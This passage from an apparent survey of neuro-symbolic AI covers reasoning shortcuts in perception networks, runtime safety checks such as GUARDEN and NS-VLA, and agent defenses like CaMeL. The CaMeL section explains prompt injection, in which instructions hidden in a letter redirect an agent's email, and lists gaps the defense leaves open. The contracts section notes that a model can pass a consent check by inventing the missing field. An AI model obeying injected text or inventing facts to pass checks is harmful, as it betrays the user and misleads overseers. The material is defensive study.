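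This solution makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the designer can fix which evidence belongs to which symbol. If the design only ensures that each symbol depends on one kind of object, the network can still swap the symbols for pedestrians and red lights. The second is that the system can separate the evidence in the image. Marconato and colleagues say that doing this in BDD-OIA, the dashcam dataset behind the stop rule, would require boxes around the objects. Hand-drawn boxes are seldom available, and boxes from a detector add errors. Even with boxes, a person waiting under a traffic signal may appear in both the pedestrian's box and the signal's.

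Finally, the training data must include examples of each hazard alone. If every pedestrian in the training images appears with a red light, a network with perfectly separate evidence for each hazard can output `pedestrian = false` every time and still stop whenever it should on those images.

### Why accuracy does not reveal a shortcut

The 27 remappings all lead to the same actions, so a test set cannot distinguish them. More images or perfect action labels would not change this. Marconato and colleagues describe a more general theorem by Yang and colleagues, which states that unless only one combination of symbols fits each answer, some network has zero loss on the answers while its loss on the symbols grows without limit.

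The fault can surface when an engineer reuses the symbols under a different rule. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* gives the example of moving the perception model to an autonomous ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency. During an emergency its rule is:

```
if pedestrian:
    stop()
else:
    go()
```

If the model classifies pedestrians as red lights, a person in the road produces `pedestrian = false` and `red_light = true`. The same model never made a wrong decision in the car, because the car stops for both, but an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights will drive on.

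Of the 26 shortcuts, 15 make the ambulance drive towards a pedestrian in at least one combination. Another 8 only make it stop at red lights that it could have passed. The other 3 always report pedestrians correctly and cause no wrong action under this rule. Two shortcuts that look the same in a test can therefore have very different consequences. These counts aren't probabilities, because training doesn't choose among the remappings at random.

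A shortcut can also spread to new symbols. Marconato and colleagues describe an engineer who adds stop signs to the car's rule and trains the network further. If `red_light` already covers several hazards, the network may treat stop signs as another kind of red light. Even when the rule never changes, the shortcut makes explanations wrong, as when the car stops for a person but records a red light as the reason. The shortcut also undermines a formal proof, because the proof can only establish how the program responds to its symbols.

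### What researchers have found in practice

Networks trained on the simplified BDD-OIA task confuse pedestrians with red lights but still decide accurately whether the car may proceed. Marconato and colleagues report that such networks tend to be very confident about the symbols they get wrong, so a low-confidence warning would rarely catch the error.

Bortolotti and colleagues built rsbench, a benchmark library for studying reasoning shortcuts, and found them in various tasks, including driving. In every rsbench task, the true symbols contain enough information to determine the right answer, so wrong symbols can't be explained by the network having to use them to encode a missing concept.

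Similar cases occur when an agent learns by trial and error. In one task that Umili and colleagues studied, an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before it reaches a door. Swapping the two symbols does no harm in that task because the agent needs both objects. The swap would matter in a new task that required only the gem.

It is unknown how often shortcuts affect deployed systems. Marconato and colleagues say the frequency is difficult to gauge, and most of the documented cases come from research benchmarks.

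### Looking for shortcuts

Engineers can check for shortcuts before training, because the number of possible shortcuts depends on the rule, the combinations in the data and the restrictions on the network. Counting by hand soon becomes impractical, since two true-or-false symbols have 4⁴ = 256 possible remappings and three have 8⁸, or about 16.8 million. The tool countrss, part of rsbench, writes the conditions as a logical formula and uses an approximate counter to estimate how many remappings satisfy it. The formula is kept manageable by assuming that each learned symbol depends on one true concept. A more recent method by Takemura and colleagues checks whether any shortcut exists. Finding none is valuable, but a large count is only a warning because the network may still learn the intended meanings.

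After training, the most direct check is to label a sample of images with the true value of each symbol and compare these labels with the network's outputs. For the car, the sample has to include pedestrians without red lights and red lights without pedestrians. A confusion matrix, a table of true values against output values, then shows which symbol the network uses for each concept.

A summary score can miss errors that are visible in the matrix. Concept collapse, for example, is 1 − p/m, where m is the number of combinations and p is the number that the network ever outputs. A shortcut that outputs (0, 1) for every stopping case uses only two of the four combinations and scores 0.5. But a complete swap uses all four and scores 0, the same as a perfect network.

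Engineers who lack labels for the symbols can train several networks and compare the symbols they output. If two networks both lead to correct decisions every time but output different values for `pedestrian` on the same input, at least one of them has learned a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence that the symbols are correct, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

### Remedies and what they cost

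The table applies the main remedies to the stop rule, assuming that every combination occurs in the data. The count includes the intended remapping.

| Remedy | Remappings left | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | Stop-or-go labels |
| Reconstruct the image from the symbols | 6 | A second network that produces images |
| Label pedestrians in every image | 4 | One extra label per image |
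| Train on the ambulance's decisions as well | 4 | A second action label per image |
| Label both symbols in every image | 1 | Two extra labels per image |
| Compute each symbol from its own evidence | 1 | Reliable separation of objects in the image |

Labeling the symbols is the most direct remedy, but a few labels may not be enough. A flexible network can match the labels on the combinations annotators covered and use wrong meanings on the rest. If annotators label both symbols in one of the three stopping combinations, 9 remappings remain. Each new symbol doubles the number of combinations, so covering them all soon requires a lot of labeling.

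A variant that needs less labelling uses prototypes, which are small sets of labelled examples for each symbol. The network classifies an image by its similarity to those examples. Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved that this can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling if the images of each concept form a clearly separate group in the network's internal representation. Street scenes, where objects overlap and vary in appearance, may not meet that condition.

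Training on several tasks helps only if the tasks separate the right concepts. The ambulance's decision in an emergency depends on pedestrians alone, so labeling it effectively just labels pedestrians and leaves the same four remappings. Marconato and colleagues show the same effect with handwritten digits. Training on the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 allows wrong readings of the digits, and adding a label for whether the first digit is larger than the second still leaves a shortcut. They suggest adding the products, 20 and 6, instead and conclude that this removes every shortcut, but the network could still swap its readings of 4 and 5, or of 3 and 2, because order affects neither a sum nor a product. Using the sum, comparison and product labels together would leave only the right readings.

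Reconstruction requires the symbols to preserve enough information to reproduce the image, so the network can no longer give the same report for two different situations. It can still swap the reports of the three stopping combinations, in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tried reconstruction on a small task, deciding whether an odd number of three bits were 1. It reduced the possible remappings from 65,536 to 576, but the trained network learned a shortcut both with and without it. The method is impractical for dashcam images because the symbols leave out the buildings, weather and other details needed to reproduce the full picture.

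An additional rule can sometimes replace labels. If the network also reports `green_light`, engineers can state that a signal is never red and green at once. When a pedestrian is in front of a green light, the car must stop but `red_light` can't be the reason, so `pedestrian` has to be true. Adding the rule takes little effort, but it only helps if the data contains such scenes and `green_light` is itself correct.

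Some unsupervised methods, which need no labels for the symbols, encourage the network to use all the symbols evenly, make less confident predictions, or assign the same symbols to slightly altered copies of an image. These methods may discourage some shortcuts, but they don't guarantee that fewer remain.

In the summary by Marconato and colleagues, no remedy tested on the driving dataset BDD-OIA prevented all shortcuts, although several others have not been tested on it. Symbol labels and prototypes each failed there, though each had prevented all shortcuts on digit addition, Kandinsky patterns (pictures of simple coloured shapes) and CLEVR. Two methods without symbol labels also failed on BDD-OIA. One spreads the reports evenly, and the other works backwards from the right action to plausible symbol values.

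Renaming the symbols after training fixes only some shortcuts. If the network has swapped the labels for pedestrians and red lights, an engineer can swap them back. But if it labels both as `red_light`, renaming can't separate them.

Systems that learn both the rule and the symbols can go wrong in more ways, because an incorrect rule can compensate for incorrect symbols. Labelling the symbols makes them more accurate but doesn't necessarily lead the system to the right rule. Developers who judge the learned programs described earlier only by their final answers could miss these errors.

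### Networks that report their own ambiguity

When a developer can't remove a shortcut, the system can still show which symbols are unreliable. A method called bears trains several perception networks to produce correct decisions while disagreeing about the symbols. One network may report pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse. Averaging their outputs then gives low confidence for both symbols but high confidence for green lights, on which the networks agree. Groups of 5 to 10 networks were enough in the experiments that Marconato and colleagues review. Annotators can then label the most uncertain symbols first, which reduces the amount of labelling needed.

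The program must preserve how the uncertain symbols depend on each other. Suppose an image shows one pedestrian, and half the networks report (1, 0) while the other half report (0, 1). Either symbol is enough to imply "stop", so the probability of stopping should be 1. If the system stores only a probability of 0.5 for each symbol and treats the two as independent, it calculates a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance that both are false. The probability of stopping then falls to 0.75, and the remaining 0.25 goes to an action that none of the networks supported.

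A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids this by using a single diffusion model that fills in the symbols step by step, so later values can depend on earlier ones. It matched or improved on bears in how well its confidence reflected its accuracy, and in symbol accuracy on unfamiliar data. Neither method establishes which value is right. The ambulance's program would still need a rule for an uncertain `pedestrian`, and the safe choice would be to stop.

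### Do pretrained models escape the problem?

The pretrained detectors in VisProg and ViperGPT learned the word "pedestrian" from pictures of pedestrians, not from stop-or-go labels that could lead them to confuse pedestrians with red lights. The original cause of reasoning shortcuts is therefore largely absent in these systems. Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to act partly like symbol labels and partly like training on many tasks. This protection may weaken if a developer trains the detector further on the final action alone.

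Pretrained models have other grounding problems, however. Marconato and colleagues cite studies in which these models failed to identify some basic visual concepts. They also cite Stein and colleagues' finding that language models asked to write both symbols and programs sometimes invented poorly grounded symbols and still reached high accuracy. This resembles a reasoning shortcut, but the existing theory of such shortcuts doesn't cover it because no fixed rule defines which remappings are possible.

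*Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examined systems in which a language model invents the symbols from the class names. For a basophil, a type of white blood cell, one such system used "presence of allergic response" as a symbol. Basophils are involved in allergies, but a picture of a single cell doesn't show an allergic response. A vision-language model asked to score that symbol will still return a number, and the program will use it.

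In Concept-RuleNet, a vision-language model first lists features that are visible in the training images, and a language model then uses this list to write the symbols and rules. This reduced invented symbols in the rules by up to 50%, so about half remained even in the best case. The method improved on earlier neuro-symbolic systems by an average of 5% across five image datasets. However, a system can choose visible symbols and still fail to recognise them correctly, and higher accuracy on the final class doesn't show that it does either well.

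### NEUPRO as a test case

*Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents NEUPRO, a system that judges from a photograph whether a robot's situation is safe. Experts write the safety rules, for example that holding scissors close to a person is unsafe. A pretrained detector, Grounding DINO, finds the objects, and a small network estimates whether relations such as `holding` and `close` are true. NEUPRO combines these estimates through the rule. During training, it compares the result with a label and passes the error back through the rule to the network, so it can learn the relations from labels for whole rules, alone or combined with partial labels for the relations.

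Rule labels alone leave the same ambiguity for the scissors rule as they do for the stop rule. One combination of `holding` and `close` is unsafe and three are safe, so 27 remappings of the combinations keep every label right. For example, the two symbols could have swapped meanings without affecting the safety judgment.

The design makes a mismatch between symbols and the world less likely in two ways. First, the network computes each relation from the features of the objects it names, so `holding` depends on the robot and the scissors, and `close` depends on the scissors and the person. The evidence still overlaps because both use the scissors. Second, several rules share relations, which acts like training on several tasks. But the data must also include scenes where scissors are near a person and not in the robot's gripper. Without them, the network can output `holding` as true in every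 image and still match all the labels.

Ye and colleagues ran two kinds of test that could expose a shortcut. First, they measured the accuracy of eight relations directly, and NEUPRO did better than two small vision-language models on each one. But they used only five test images per relation. If each image tests a relation once, a network that is right 80% of the time will get all five right in about a third of such tests. Second, they reused relations with new objects and in new tasks, and accuracy stayed high. The same kind of change exposes the fault in the ambulance, so this result is better evidence than accuracy on the original task.

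NEUPRO judged 92% of the scenes correctly across all seven tasks, compared with 55% for Qwen3.5 9B, the better of the two vision-language models. In one task, holding an object above a laptop was unsafe only if the object was hard. Without the rules in its prompt, Qwen3.5 scored 0% on the hard objects and 96% on the soft ones, which means it called nearly everything safe. NEUPRO scored 100% on both, using background knowledge about which objects are hard.

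These results make a complete failure of grounding unlikely in the tested scenes. They don't show whether the rule labels produced the right meanings, because none of the six experiments separates the effects of the pretrained detector, the shared rules and any labels for individual relations. The paper cites no work on reasoning shortcuts and doesn't count how many shortcuts its rules permit. Anyone who deploys the system would need a larger labelled sample for each relation, including scenes where relations that usually occur together appear separately.

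### How ordinary errors accumulate

A perception model whose symbols have the right meanings still makes mistakes. Ye and colleagues note that when Grounding DINO fails to detect an object, NEUPRO has no information about it, so no rule about that object can apply. Such errors are more likely in longer programs, which tend to make more perception calls. If a program needs ten calls to be right, each is right 98% of the time, and errors are independent, then all ten will be right about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). At 95% per call, this falls to about 60%.

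Errors in the same photograph are often not independent, because fog or glare can make several calls fail together. The program would have correct inputs 98% of the time if all ten calls always failed on the same images, but only 80% of the time if no two calls ever failed on the same image. The accuracy of the separate calls therefore gives only a range, and developers have to measure the whole program to know where in that range it falls.

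The program's logic also determines which errors matter. When a pedestrian and a red light are both present, the car stops even if the model misses one of them, but when there is no red light, missing the pedestrian can make the car drive on. An average error rate hides this difference, so a safety test should report missed pedestrians separately from false alarms.

### Carrying uncertainty through the program

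A program can keep several possible values for a symbol until it has to act. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, by Barnaby, Chen and colleagues (2025), does this while searching for a program that matches a user's examples. Without this, errors in perception can make the search reject the correct program. In one case, the user wants to crop photographs to the people holding baseball bats. The detector misses one bat, so the correct program produces two pictures instead of the three in the user's example, and the search would reject it.

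The method, called SmartLabel, uses conformal prediction, which replaces the network's single answer with a set of possible answers. Developers run the network on labelled examples and measure how poorly the true answer fits the network's output. They then set a cut-off so that the set contains the true answer with a chosen high probability. The guarantee depends on new images being similar to the labelled ones.

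Barnaby and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten ledger, where a user wants to count the amounts above 5. For four handwritten digits, the network returns the sets {3}, {0, 8}, {6, 9} and {7}. The last two amounts are certainly above 5 and the first is not, so the count is 2 if the second digit is a 0 and 3 if it is an 8. The program therefore returns {2, 3}, and it remains a candidate if the user says that the right count is 2.

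Keeping more possibilities also keeps more wrong programs. For example, a program that counts the digits below 4 returns {1, 2}, which also contains the user's answer. SmartLabel therefore prompts the user for another example or for the label of one image. It chooses the question that removes the most programs in the worst case. With the four candidate programs in the ledger example, asking about the second digit removes at least one program whatever the answer, while asking about the third may remove none.

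SmartLabel found the intended program in 98% of 112 tasks, which covered image editing, arithmetic on pictures of digits, and image search. It needed 4.9 rounds of questions on average. Earlier methods that asked questions but trusted each perception result succeeded in at most 65% of the tasks.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. Five images with four possible labels each have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and this number grows exponentially with the number of images. SmartLabel reduces the computation by working backwards from the user's answer. For example, if the program that counts digits below 4 must return 2, the uncertain second digit must be 0, which halves the combinations left to check.

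Systems that use probabilities instead of sets face a similar trade-off between accuracy and computation. The exact sum over all combinations, as in the earlier stop-rule example, grows quickly with the number of symbols, although Marconato and colleagues describe ways to rewrite the rule that often keep it manageable. As a shortcut, NEUPRO gives an "or" statement approximately the highest probability among its alternatives. Suppose a robot has a 20% chance of hitting each of ten objects. The highest probability is 20%, but if the risks are independent, the chance of hitting at least one object is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. With a safety threshold of 50%, the approximation would allow a movement that the exact calculation rules out.

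SmartLabel's sets help choose a program, but the same idea could guide a running one. If `pedestrian` could be true or false and `red_light` is false, the stop rule returns {stop, go}, and a cautious car would stop. The chance of an error still grows with the number of sets. If each of ten sets contains the true value 98% of the time, all ten are guaranteed to be right together only 80% of the time. To guarantee 98% for all ten, each set would need to be right 99.8% of the time, which means larger sets and more unnecessary stops.

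The guarantee is also an average over all images, so it can hide the most dangerous errors. If only 1% of the images contain a pedestrian, a network that never reports one is right for 99% of images. Sets that always contain only "false" would then meet the 98% target. Developers can prevent this by setting the cut-off separately for images with pedestrians, but they need enough labelled examples of those images. They could also use these labels to check whether the network mistakes pedestrians for something else.

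## Enforcing safety rules while the program runs

An interpreter can enforce a safety rule at two points in a run. After perception, it can check whether the symbols describe a forbidden situation, such as a worker without a helmet on a building site. Before running an action, it can check the action and its inputs, and block the action if they break a rule.

For the car, a check before the action could replace every direct call to `go()`:

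```
def checked_go():
    if pedestrian is False and red_light is False:
        go()
    else:
        stop()
```

The check accepts only an explicit `False`, so unlike the original Python rule, it also stops the car when a reading is missing. But it reads the same symbols as the program, so if the detector reports `pedestrian = False` while someone is in the road, both the program and the check are wrong.

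### Turning a written regulation into a program

*Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) describes GUARDEN, a system that checks images against written regulations. It turns each regulation into a tree. The leaves are atomic statements that are true or false of an image. Each describes either one object's state ("the container is open") or a relation between two objects ("the box is inside the corridor"). The other nodes combine these statements with "and", "or" and "not". GUARDEN reports a violation if the whole tree is true.

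A language model builds the tree from the top down. It proposes an operator and a set of smaller rules, and a verifier, also a language model, scores the proposal and comments on it. The first model revises its proposal until the verifier judges the rule atomic, or the score reaches its maximum or stops improving. GUARDEN keeps the best version and repeats the process for each smaller rule. The tree is built once per regulation, before the system receives any images.

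Under one section of New York City's building code, nothing may reduce the required width of an exit route. In plain words, the central part of GUARDEN's tree for this rule is:

```
there is an object x such that
    x is an obstruction
    AND x is inside the corridor
    AND NOT (x is a permitted projection)
```

Kim and colleagues apply it to a picture of a corridor with a window air conditioner sticking out into it. The check then runs in five steps:

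1. A vision-language model lists the objects and relations to look for. It names the air conditioner as a possible obstruction, although the tree contains only the general word.
2. A detector draws boxes around the objects, a text reader extracts any writing, and another network estimates depth. If the detector's confidence in an object is below 0.8, a vision-language model suggests other words for it and the detector tries again.
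3. Fixed geometric rules determine the relations. The air conditioner's box lies entirely within the corridor's, so "inside" is true. A vision-language model judges states, such as whether an object is an obstruction.
4. The system collects the results in a scene graph. A statement counts as true if it appears in the graph and as false if it doesn't.
5. The interpreter evaluates the tree. The air conditioner is an obstruction, is inside the corridor and isn't a permitted projection, so the result is a violation.

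Only the geometry and the final evaluation follow fixed rules. Neural networks supply everything that these rules operate on.

When a regulation changes, the developer can compile the new version into a tree instead of retraining a network. Until 2022, a British rule on gambling advertisements prohibited content that appealed more to children than to adults. The revised rule prohibits content that appeals strongly to children, regardless of its appeal to adults, unless the advertiser has taken steps to limit the risk. For a casino advertisement with a cartoon mascot, the tree for the old rule returned no violation and the tree for the new rule returned one, matching the rulings. This is a single chosen case, so it doesn't show how reliably recompilation works.

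### What a missed object does to the result

Because GUARDEN treats a missing statement as false, the effect of a missed object depends on where the object appears in the rule. Consider a simplified rule for a building site, where a violation means "worker present and no helmet":

| Actual scene | What the detector misses | `worker` | `helmet` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker with helmet | Nothing | true | true | No violation |
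| Worker with helmet | The helmet | true | false | False alarm |
| Worker without helmet | Nothing | true | false | Violation |
| Worker without helmet | The worker | false | false | False clearance |

If the neural model misses a helmet, "no helmet" becomes true and the program raises a false alarm, which a supervisor can dismiss after looking at the picture. But if the model misses a worker, the whole rule becomes false, so nobody receives an alert or has a reason to check the picture.

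False detections have the opposite effects. If the detector mistakes a yellow bucket for a helmet, the program clears a worker who has none, and if it mistakes a coat on a hook for a worker, the program raises a false alarm. A single confidence threshold for all objects, such as the 0.8 that GUARDEN uses, is therefore a poor fit for this rule. A designer who mainly wants to avoid missed violations would set a low threshold for workers and a high one for helmets.

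Missed objects are common enough to matter. Kim and colleagues measured how often the detector's first attempt fell below the threshold although the object was visible. The system stores and reuses alternative words that worked, and after it had processed 500 to 600 atomic statements, the first-attempt failure rate settled at about 10% for construction images and 20% for food-safety images. Searching for other words can then recover some of these objects. If the search fails, the graph has no entry for the object, and the interpreter can't distinguish "the detector found no worker" from "there is no worker". A third value, "unknown", would let the system send such images to a person.

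The simplified rule has another fault that better detection wouldn't fix. If the picture shows two workers and one helmet, `helmet` is true and the rule reports no violation. The rule has to be "there is a worker with no helmet on that worker's head", which requires a relation between the worker and the helmet. When Kim and colleagues tested GUARDEN without relations, its score on construction images fell from 86.4 to 52.0.

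### How well GUARDEN performed

These are F1 scores, which combine recall (the share of actual violations that a system reports) and precision (the share of its reports that are right). Kim and colleagues built a benchmark of 24,000 unsafe cases and 10,000 hard safe cases from food hygiene, construction, social media posts and advertising. They made most of the safe cases by editing an unsafe image to remove only the violation, for example by adding a required item.

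GUARDEN's average F1 was 78.7, which is 9.8 points above the best of six other methods. All the methods used the same vision-language model, Gemma 4 26B, to examine the test images. The three highest-scoring baselines were ETA, which asks the model for a judgement and samples more answers when the first is uncertain; SafeCLIP, which measures how similar an image is to the text of a rule; and CompAgent, which lets a language model choose visual tools one at a time.

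| Domain | GUARDEN's recall | Best other recall | GUARDEN's F1 | Best other F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 89.3% | 83.7% (ETA) | 84.4 | 82.6 (ETA) |
| Construction | 92.9% | 95.8% (ETA) | 86.4 | 84.2 (SafeCLIP) |
| Social media | 70.0% | 54.9% (CompAgent) | 69.0 | 59.5 (CompAgent) |
| Advertising | 69.8% | 73.4% (ETA) | 74.9 | 57.4 (ETA) |

Most of the gain came from social media and advertising. The difference for food, 1.8 points, is smaller than the variation between GUARDEN's runs. In construction, ETA missed 4.2% of violations, compared with 7.1% for GUARDEN, so ETA may be the better choice where a missed violation is much worse than a false alarm. However, its precision is lower, working out at about 74% compared with 81% for GUARDEN. In advertising, ETA and SafeCLIP (71.9%) both had higher recall than GUARDEN, but fewer than half of the violations ETA reported were real, compared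 with about 81% of GUARDEN's.

A stronger model can also find more violations without any program. When Kim and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 Pro the advertising rules directly, it found 96.7% of the violations, though its F1 of 70.3 was below GUARDEN's. On social media posts, the same model found only 26.6% of the violations.

GUARDEN's clearest advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms about emotive subjects. When a social media image was paired with a rule that didn't apply to it, Gemma alone reported a violation in 12.1% of cases and GUARDEN in 2.0%. The rule against violent and graphic content was an exception, where GUARDEN increased false alarms from 2.8% to 8.2%.

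These results also depend on the scene graph. When Kim and colleagues kept the tree but had the vision-language model judge each atomic statement directly from the image, without a scene graph, the average F1 fell to 68.6, about the same as ETA's 68.9. GUARDEN's advantage nearly disappeared on an outside benchmark with a simpler list of safety categories, where it scored 71.1 and CLUE, a method that checks separate conditions, scored 70.8.

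Errors in the tree can make a rule almost useless. For a British rule on undisclosed advertising, the compiler left out a condition about when the rule applies, and F1 for that rule was 1.3. An audit by three language models found the omission, which was easy to repair because the tree was explicit. Adding the condition raised F1 to 100. Most compilation errors in this domain came from vague words such as "large" or "many", which can't be made precise by combining conditions with "and", "or" and "not".

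Image generators produced all the test pictures, so the results may not apply to images from real site cameras. The system also takes 8.6 to 11.6 seconds per image. That may be fast enough for reviewing an advertisement before publication, but a car at 50 km/h travels at least 119 metres in that time.

### Checking where a value came from

When an agent that reads email and websites takes a dangerous action, the cause is often text that someone else wrote. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider puts instructions in a document so that the agent's language model follows them as if they came from the user. Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL (2025) to prevent this without changing the model.

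As Tallam and Miller describe it, CaMeL uses two language models. The first writes the plan from the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trustworthy. The second handles untrusted text and must return its answers in a fixed format. The interpreter labels every value with its source and who may access it, and checks these labels against the tool's policy before each tool call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send a floor plan to a plumber whose email address is in a letter. The first model writes a plan without receiving the letter:

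```
letter  = read_file("plumber_letter")
address = extract(letter, "the plumber's email address")
drawing = read_file("floor_plan")
send_email(to=address, attachment=drawing)
```

The interpreter then records these values:

| Value | Content | Recorded origin |
|---|---|---|
| `letter` | The text of the letter | Outside sender |
| `address` | One email address | Outside sender, through the letter |
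| `drawing` | The floor plan | The user |

When the interpreter reaches `send_email`, it checks where both inputs came from. According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL by default rejects any call whose inputs contain untrusted data, directly or indirectly. The address came from the letter, so the interpreter doesn't send the email. If the user had typed the address in the request, the interpreter would allow the call.

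As with Baya's fixed program, instructions hidden in the letter can change the value of `address` but can't add a line to the plan. The provenance check then blocks the call that would send the floor plan to that address. The check doesn't need to recognise the attack, so rewording the attack doesn't get it through. For the same reason, the check also rejects the call when the letter contains no attack.

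SPA checks labels on a complete plan before running any of it, so it would have rejected this request before opening either file. CaMeL checks during the run, when earlier actions may already have taken effect. If the plan had first cancelled an appointment with another plumber, the cancellation would stand even though the email was never sent. However, a check during the run can use actual values. For example, a policy could allow the email if the extracted address is already among the user's contacts, which nobody can know until the agent has read the letter.

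CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks on AgentDojo, according to Tallam and Miller. They don't give a figure for the same agent without CaMeL, so it is unclear how much CaMeL reduces task completion. The reduction can't be more than 33 percentage points, and it is probably less because unprotected agents fail some tasks too. Label checks nearly halved the number of tasks that SPA completed on this benchmark, but the two systems differ too much for that result to apply to CaMeL.

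Tallam and Miller, of the security company SentinelAI, attribute many of CaMeL's failures to treating all untrusted data as equally risky. They propose three levels of checks instead, but don't test the idea. Reading public information would need only a basic provenance check. Changing something in the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if any input is untrusted. Sending an email or transferring money would need the full check and stronger approval from the user. This might allow more legitimate work, but it relies on users to read each confirmation, and people who receive many warnings tend to approve them without reading.

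They also identify several problems that the provenance check leaves open:

- The user's request may itself contain hostile text, for example if someone has persuaded the user to paste it in. CaMeL would build its plan from that text.
- CaMeL doesn't check what the agent finally tells the user. A summary may repeat a false instruction from a document, and the user may then carry it out.
- Information can escape without passing through a labelled value. If a program makes one web request for each item on a confidential list, an outsider who counts the requests learns the length of the list. Errors and running times can reveal information in similar ways.
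- Every tool needs a policy. An organisation with hundreds of tools may end up with inconsistent or outdated rules.
- The second model adds delay, particularly when it has to read many documents.

Provenance checks also do not protect against ordinary model errors. If the first model misinterprets the request and attaches the wrong file, the call will still pass if all the inputs came from the user.

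### Contracts around model calls

A contract checks the content of a value, so it can catch some errors that provenance misses. The idea comes from an established software design method that gives each component preconditions for its inputs and postconditions for its outputs. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) applies this idea to language model calls.

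For the `extract` call in the floor plan example, a contract could contain these conditions:

- Precondition: the letter contains some text.
- Output type: one string in the form of an email address.
- Postcondition: the same string appears in the letter.

The software checks the input's type and precondition, calls the model, then checks the output's type and postcondition. If a check fails, the software adds the error message to the prompt and calls the model again for a corrected value, up to a fixed number of times. The prompt keeps the earlier error messages so that the model is less likely to repeat a mistake.

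The postcondition in this example catches an address that the model invented, but it misses an attacker's address because that address is in the letter. The provenance check stops the attacker's address regardless of its content, but it doesn't detect errors the model makes when copying an address.

Retries can weaken a contract. Suppose the letter contains no usable address and the contract checks only the format. If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing an invented address that passes, the chance that at least one of five attempts passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Letting the model correct inputs that fail a precondition can create a related problem. If a form must contain the customer's consent, the model can satisfy that precondition by filling in the missing field, without any consent from the customer. Retries are therefore safer for correcting an answer's format than for supplying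 missing facts.

In Leoveanu-Condrei's design, the program's original function always runs, even after the last attempt to satisfy the contract has failed. The function can then return a safe default, but it can also return the model's unchecked output. This keeps the system working, which may be reasonable for a draft that a person will read, but for `send_email` it would make the contract only a warning. A designer who wants the contract to prevent an action has to write the function so that it does nothing after a failure.

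Leoveanu-Condrei treats contract satisfaction as probabilistic and measures it as the share of runs in which every condition passes. To simplify the calculation, the paper multiplies the success rates of groups of conditions as if the groups were independent. The result can differ from the true rate when the groups are correlated, as several perception calls on one photograph can be. The paper reports no benchmark results, so it doesn't establish how often contracts prevent errors in practice.

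### When a robot step counts as finished

A robot following a plan needs to determine when one step is complete and the next can begin. If it starts to place a bowl it never picked up, the rest of the plan is useless and could be dangerous. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a symbolic check of when to move to the next step to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements.

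A fixed grammar first divides the instruction into steps. "Put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it" becomes: pick up the bowl, place it in the drawer, close the drawer. A pointer marks the current step, and the network receives that step along with the full instruction. A small neural classifier estimates whether the step is complete, but its judgment alone isn't enough. At each decision, the pointer moves forward one step only if all four of these conditions hold:

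(current step is not the last) ∧ (d ≥ 2) ∧ (Γ = 1) ∧ (p > 0.5)

Here d counts the decisions since the pointer last moved, p is the classifier's estimated probability that the step is complete, and Γ is the result of the symbolic check, or gate. The gate uses only the commands to the gripper and the measured distance between its fingers:

| Step | What the gate requires |
|---|---|
| Pick | The last command was to close the gripper, and the fingers are still apart because something is between them |
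| Place, turn on, turn off | The gripper held something during this step, and the last command was to open it |
| Open, close, push | Nothing |

The gate therefore uses evidence that is independent of the camera model. If the model misclassifies an empty gripper as full, the fingers will still have closed completely, so the pointer will stay at "pick". Reasoning shortcuts can't affect the gate either, because engineers fixed the meanings of its symbols and training can't change them.

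Zhu and colleagues prove a proposition they call "certified execution", which states that whatever the classifier has learned, the pointer goes through the steps in order, never skips one or goes back, stays at each step except the last for a minimum time, and leaves it only when the gate allows. The proof follows directly from the four conditions, all of which must hold before the pointer moves. A faulty classifier can therefore delay a step or signal too readily for the pointer to move, but it can't override the gate.

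"Certified" guarantees less than a reader may assume. The gate confirms that the gripper is holding something, which could be a plate instead of the bowl. It accepts "place" even if the robot releases the bowl on the floor. It always passes "open", "close" and "push", so moving to the next step depends only on the classifier and the minimum time. The proposition doesn't cover the final step, because the pointer never leaves it. In the bowl example, that step is closing the drawer, so no symbolic check confirms that the drawer is shut.

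The rule against going back also causes a problem if the bowl slips out of the gripper on the way to the drawer. The pointer can't return to "pick", although the network may still try to recover because it also receives the full instruction. The gate also doesn't check the robot's movements, so the network could swing the arm into a person while the pointer follows every rule.

Zhu and colleagues measured how well the pointer matched events in a simulator on multi-step tasks. With the gate, the step's intended effect occurred no later than three action chunks (sequences of up to eight movements) after the pointer moved for 68.2% of moves, compared with 23.2% without the gate. Nearly a third of the moves that satisfied the gate were still premature or wrong.

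The gate raised the task success rate only slightly, from 39.0% to 40.6%, or eight more episodes out of 500. On a real robot arm, NS-VLA succeeded in 60 of 100 trials, compared with 40 for the network it builds on, but the two systems differ in several ways. The gate mainly makes the record of the robot's progress more reliable. To confirm that the drawer is shut, an engineer could fit it with a contact switch and require the switch's signal before the robot reports the task as complete.

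## Proving properties before the program runs

A check during a run examines only the steps that the run takes. A plan with ten independent yes-or-no branches has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes, and each run follows one of them, so the check can't detect a fault on another route until a run follows it. A proof completed before the program runs covers every route, including those through loops that can repeat any number of times.

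SPA's label check is a proof of this kind because it examines every branch of a plan in advance, but it covers only where each value may go. Many safety rules instead concern the order of actions, or an action the plan must include.

### A plan as a state machine

CaMeL checks each tool call when the run reaches it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a stage that checks the whole plan first. Slightly simplified, their example is a plan to message a colleague called Bob:

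```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = extract(messages, "Bob's email address")
send_direct_message(recipient=email, body="Meeting at 3pm")
```

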